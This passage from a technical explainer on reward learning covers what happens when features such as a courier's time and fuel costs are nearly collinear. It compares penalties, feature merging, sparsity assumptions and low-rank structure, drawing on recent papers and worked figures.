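The calculation uses a quadratic approximation, which is rough when the data contain only about five conflicts. If the courier takes route A in all five, the likelihood has no finite maximum. With the penalty at κ = 2.5, the estimate of θ₁ − θ₂ is 1.04, which means a 74 per cent chance of taking route A in a conflict. In small samples, the penalty may be most useful for preventing infinite estimates. Ramponi and colleagues suggest an L2 penalty for a similar reason, to avoid numerical problems when their matrix is nearly singular, though their error bounds apply to the unpenalised estimate.

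The penalty also raises the curvature of the loss from λ to λ + κ/N, which improves any bound that divides by the smallest eigenvalue. However, such a bound then measures the distance to the best penalised weights, not to the true ones. Raising the courier's smallest eigenvalue from 0.0025 to 0.25, its value at ρ = 0, would take a κ of about 250. The estimate would then keep 1 per cent of the difference between the weights and two thirds of their sum. (The κ in Zhu and colleagues' comparison bound causes no such bias, because it isn't part of the loss.)

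Unlike the unpenalised fit, a penalised fit depends on the units. If a change of units makes the fuel figures ten times as large, the fuel weight becomes a tenth as large and the penalty hardly shrinks it. Whitening the features before penalising removes most of the penalty's benefit. Every direction then has information N = 1000, so κ = 2.5 shrinks each weight by only 0.25%, including the one that needed more shrinkage.

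### Merging or dropping a feature

Merging time and fuel into one feature forces their weights to be equal. To see what this costs, split the reward difference between the routes into two parts:

θ·x = ½(θ₁+θ₂)(x₁+x₂) + ½(θ₁−θ₂)(x₁−x₂).

The merged feature can represent only the part of the reward that depends on x₁+x₂. The part that depends on x₁−x₂ is zero when the features agree, so merging does no harm in that case. When they conflict, x₁−x₂ = 2 and the merged reward is wrong by θ₁−θ₂. The learned reward implies that the courier is indifferent between the routes.

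If the learner drops fuel instead, most of fuel's weight shifts to time. The fitted weight on time is about θ₁ + ρθ₂, and the reward difference when time and fuel conflict is wrong by (1+ρ)θ₂.

The next table compares five learners after they observe 1000 choices by a courier with weights (0.8, 0.2) at ρ = 0.99. Every choice in the second city is a conflict. Losses are per choice and include entropy. Losses for learners with both features use the quadratic approximation.

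| Learner | Average inferred reward difference in a conflict (true value 0.6) | Loss in first city | Loss in second city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both features, no penalty | 0.6 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Both features, κ = 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.0007 | 0.035 |
| Time and fuel merged | 0 | 0.0007 | 0.044 |
| Fuel dropped | 1.0 | 0.0006 | 0.017 |
| Time dropped | −1.0 | 0.002 | 0.29 |

With so little data, merging the features works better than keeping both without a penalty, even in the second city, though keeping both with a penalty does slightly better there. But the merged learner's loss in the second city stays at 0.044 however much data is collected in the first, while the unpenalised learner's loss falls as 1/N and drops below 0.044 after about 2,300 choices. Dropping fuel does best only because this courier cares little about fuel. Dropping time is far worse, though results from the first city barely show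 it.

Automatic selection doesn't solve this problem if it scores each feature separately, as the method in *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* (2024) does. That method ranks features by how strongly each is associated with trajectory probability, so near-copies receive nearly equal scores.

Bondade (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Interpretable and Reliable Keystroke Biomarkers in Parkinson's Disease*, merged two features in a real application. The study fits an entropy-regularised reward to the typing of each of 85 people, 42 of whom have Parkinson's disease, and treats each keystroke as a choice among five time intervals. The original reward had separate features for staying close to the recent average interval and to the previous interval. These features had a correlation of 1.000 across the five options in a typical context, and the fit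 divided the weight between them almost arbitrarily. Bondade replaced them with the distance from the midpoint of the two reference values. The study lost little by this change, because its medical measure is the weight on speed, which had a correlation of −0.61 with symptom severity.

It's less clear that merging improved the speed weight. Bondade attributes the positive speed weights of 17.6 per cent of the participants to the duplicated features, but exact copies can't cause this, because the weight on speed is the same however the fit divides the remaining weight between the copies. About a quarter of participants still had a positive speed weight after the merger. The merged feature also correlates with speed at 0.946 in typical contexts, so a milder version of the problem remains.

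Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, measure how reward models perform when features that were perfectly correlated in training no longer are. In a simulated task, a robot had to pick up the larger of two cubes, which was always red in the training comparisons. A neural reward model ranked 98 per cent of new pairs correctly when the larger cube was still red, but only 54 per cent after the colours were swapped. With camera images as input, accuracy fell from 83 to 17 per cent, so the model had mostly learned colour. In three other tasks with the same design, the drop was smaller when the model received the state directly.

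Hwang and colleagues then added the reason for each preference, such as "the cube is larger". They represent the reason as a direction in the model's feature space and train the model to explain the preference by that direction alone. Trained on two tasks together, this model scored 82 per cent on the picking task after the colour swap, and 78 per cent when only a quarter of the comparisons came with a reason. Doubling the comparisons to 2,000 raised the score to 91 per cent, while models without reasons improved only slightly. A stated reason identifies which of the two correlated features deserves the weight, which the data alone do not. In these experiments, however, a program generated the reasons and they were always correct.

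### Assuming that most weights are zero

A reward is sparse if at most k of its d weights are non-zero. For rewards learned from comparisons, Yao, He and Gastpar (2025) prove in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* that sparsity lowers the best possible squared error, measured in the covariance-weighted norm, from order d/N to order k·log(d/k)/N. With d = 2048 and k = 92, the numerator falls from 2048 to about 285.

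Reaching this rate means searching through all sets of k features, which is rarely feasible. The practical alternative is an L1 penalty (called the Lasso in linear regression), which is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values and can set weights exactly to zero. Yao and colleagues bound the squared error of this method by order √(k·log d/N) without any condition on the eigenvalues. The faster rate k·log d/N, and any guarantee for the weights themselves, require a restricted eigenvalue condition. This condition requires uᵀΣu to be at least ½‖u‖² for every error vector u that is concentrated on some set of at most k features, meaning that the absolute values of its entries outside the set sum to at most three times the sum for those inside.

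This condition ignores many directions but still includes the one that matters for near-copies. Suppose the courier cares only about time, so that k = 1. The error (1,−1) has entries of equal size inside and outside the set {time}, so it counts, and the condition fails whenever ρ exceeds ½. *Sparse Additive Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) interprets a similar condition as coverage of the features, which can fail because the data rarely include a relevant action or because certain features are nearly collinear along a sparse direction. When λ_min approaches zero, *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* (2025) bounds only the covariance-weighted error and not the weight error, which is enough to find a good policy.

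Yao and colleagues also tested the L1 penalty on a reward model built on a language model with 2048 fixed features. The penalty improved the accuracy of predicted preferences by at least 3 per cent and kept 4 to 8 per cent of the weights. This is evidence that sparsity helps prediction, but not that the penalty kept the right features.

Choosing the right features also requires the irrepresentable condition, which limits how well the relevant features can predict each irrelevant one. *High-Dimensional Data with Measurement Error* (2026) describes this condition as sufficient and essentially necessary for the Lasso. *Counterfactual Operator Relevance for PDE Discovery* (2025) states it together with a minimum size for the non-zero weights. For a courier who cares only about time, the condition requires ρ to be below 1, so it only just holds at ρ = 0.99. The penalty must be large enough to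 exclude fuel despite the noise, but small enough to keep time. In the quadratic approximation, the number of choices needed for this grows roughly as (1+ρ)/(1−ρ), the condition number of M.

If the true weights are (0.8, 0.2), the reward isn't sparse. The L1 penalty is the same for (0.8, 0.2), (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 0), because all three have an L1 norm of 1, so the estimate depends on a few noisy choices in which time and fuel conflict. With 1000 choices at ρ = 0.99 and a small penalty, the learner would drop fuel in about a third of samples and time in about 4 per cent.

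Recent work on linear regression weakens the conditions on the features, but each result needs something else in return:

- Buhai (2025), in *Lasso and Partially-Rotated Designs*, allows the irrelevant features to be arbitrarily correlated with one another. Combinations of relevant features must be nearly uncorrelated with combinations of irrelevant ones. Twenty near-copies of a rain feature would do no harm to a courier who ignores the weather, but an irrelevant near-copy of time would violate the condition.
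- Chandrasekaran, Meka and Stavropoulos (2025), in *Sparse Linear Regression is Easy on Random Supports*, allow almost any features. Their efficient algorithm needs a number of samples that grows with the square of the logarithm of the logarithm of a condition number, so raising that number from 10³ to 10³⁰⁰ multiplies the requirement by only about 11. But the relevant features must be a random subset of all features, and the guarantee covers predictions, not weights.
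- *Stability Selection via Variable Decorrelation* (2025) makes the features orthogonal before applying the Lasso. This satisfies the irrepresentable condition if every relevant feature comes before the irrelevant features that are correlated with it.

In the courier example, the order of the features changes how many weights are non-zero. If time comes first, the learner replaces fuel with the part of fuel that time doesn't predict, and a courier who cares only about time still has one non-zero weight. If fuel comes first, the learner replaces time instead, and the same courier has two. Choosing the order well therefore requires a good guess, in advance, at which features the courier cares about.

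Random relevance is also a doubtful assumption for rewards, because designers usually include features they expect to matter, and features that measure similar things often matter together.

### Structure over time and across people

Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, apply sparsity to changes in the reward over time instead of to feature weights. They assume that the reward changes rarely during an episode and look for the fewest changes that explain an entropy-regularised expert. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step, extending each interval for as long as a single reward fits all of it, then starting a new one. They prove that this finds the smallest number of changes in polynomial time if the learner knows the policy exactly. The rewards may still not be unique.

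With demonstrations, the learner has to allow for errors in the logarithm of each action probability. If the expert takes an action with probability at least α and the learner has seen n choices in that state at that step, the error is at most

e/(α − e), where e = √(log(2/δ)/(2n)),

with probability at least 1 − δ, provided e is below α. On a 5-by-5 grid with 50 steps and five true changes, the algorithm found all five with 8 million trajectories, 3.5 on average with 1 million and 1.1 with 200,000. It never found too many, since looser error limits allow a simpler reward to fit.

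Shehab and colleagues also consider rewards that combine a few unknown features with weights that vary over time. If each time step's reward is a column of a matrix, the matrix's rank is the number of features required. Minimising the rank is hard, so they minimise the sum of the singular values instead. The learner doesn't have to supply any features, but it recovers them only up to a change of basis. Any invertible mixture of time and fuel would fit equally well, so the individual weights have no meaning until someone fixes the basis. When the learner has to allow for errors in the policy, this approach may also merge features that are near-copies, since one feature can then explain both.

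The recovered rewards transferred well to two new grids, one with barriers and one with cells that were hard to leave. The average log-likelihood of the true expert's behaviour was −1.252 and −1.244 under the recovered rewards, compared with −1.250 and −1.222 under the true ones. Reusing the old policy gave −1.285 and −1.302. The learner had the expert's exact policy in this test, so the results don't show how many demonstrations are needed for this kind of transfer.

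A low-rank assumption can also link the reward functions of different people. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a method that learns K basic reward functions from many people's comparisons, so that each new person needs only K weights. Suppose earlier data show that all couriers value time four times as much as fuel and differ only in how strongly they care about both. A new courier's weights are then s·(0.8, 0.2), and choices where the features agree are enough to estimate the single unknown s. With 1000 choices at ρ = 0.99, this assumption reduces the standard error of θ₁ − θ₂ from 0.9 to about 0.04. If this courier in fact cares more about fuel, the estimate will be just as precise but have the wrong sign, and the few choices where the features conflict will hardly reveal the mistake.
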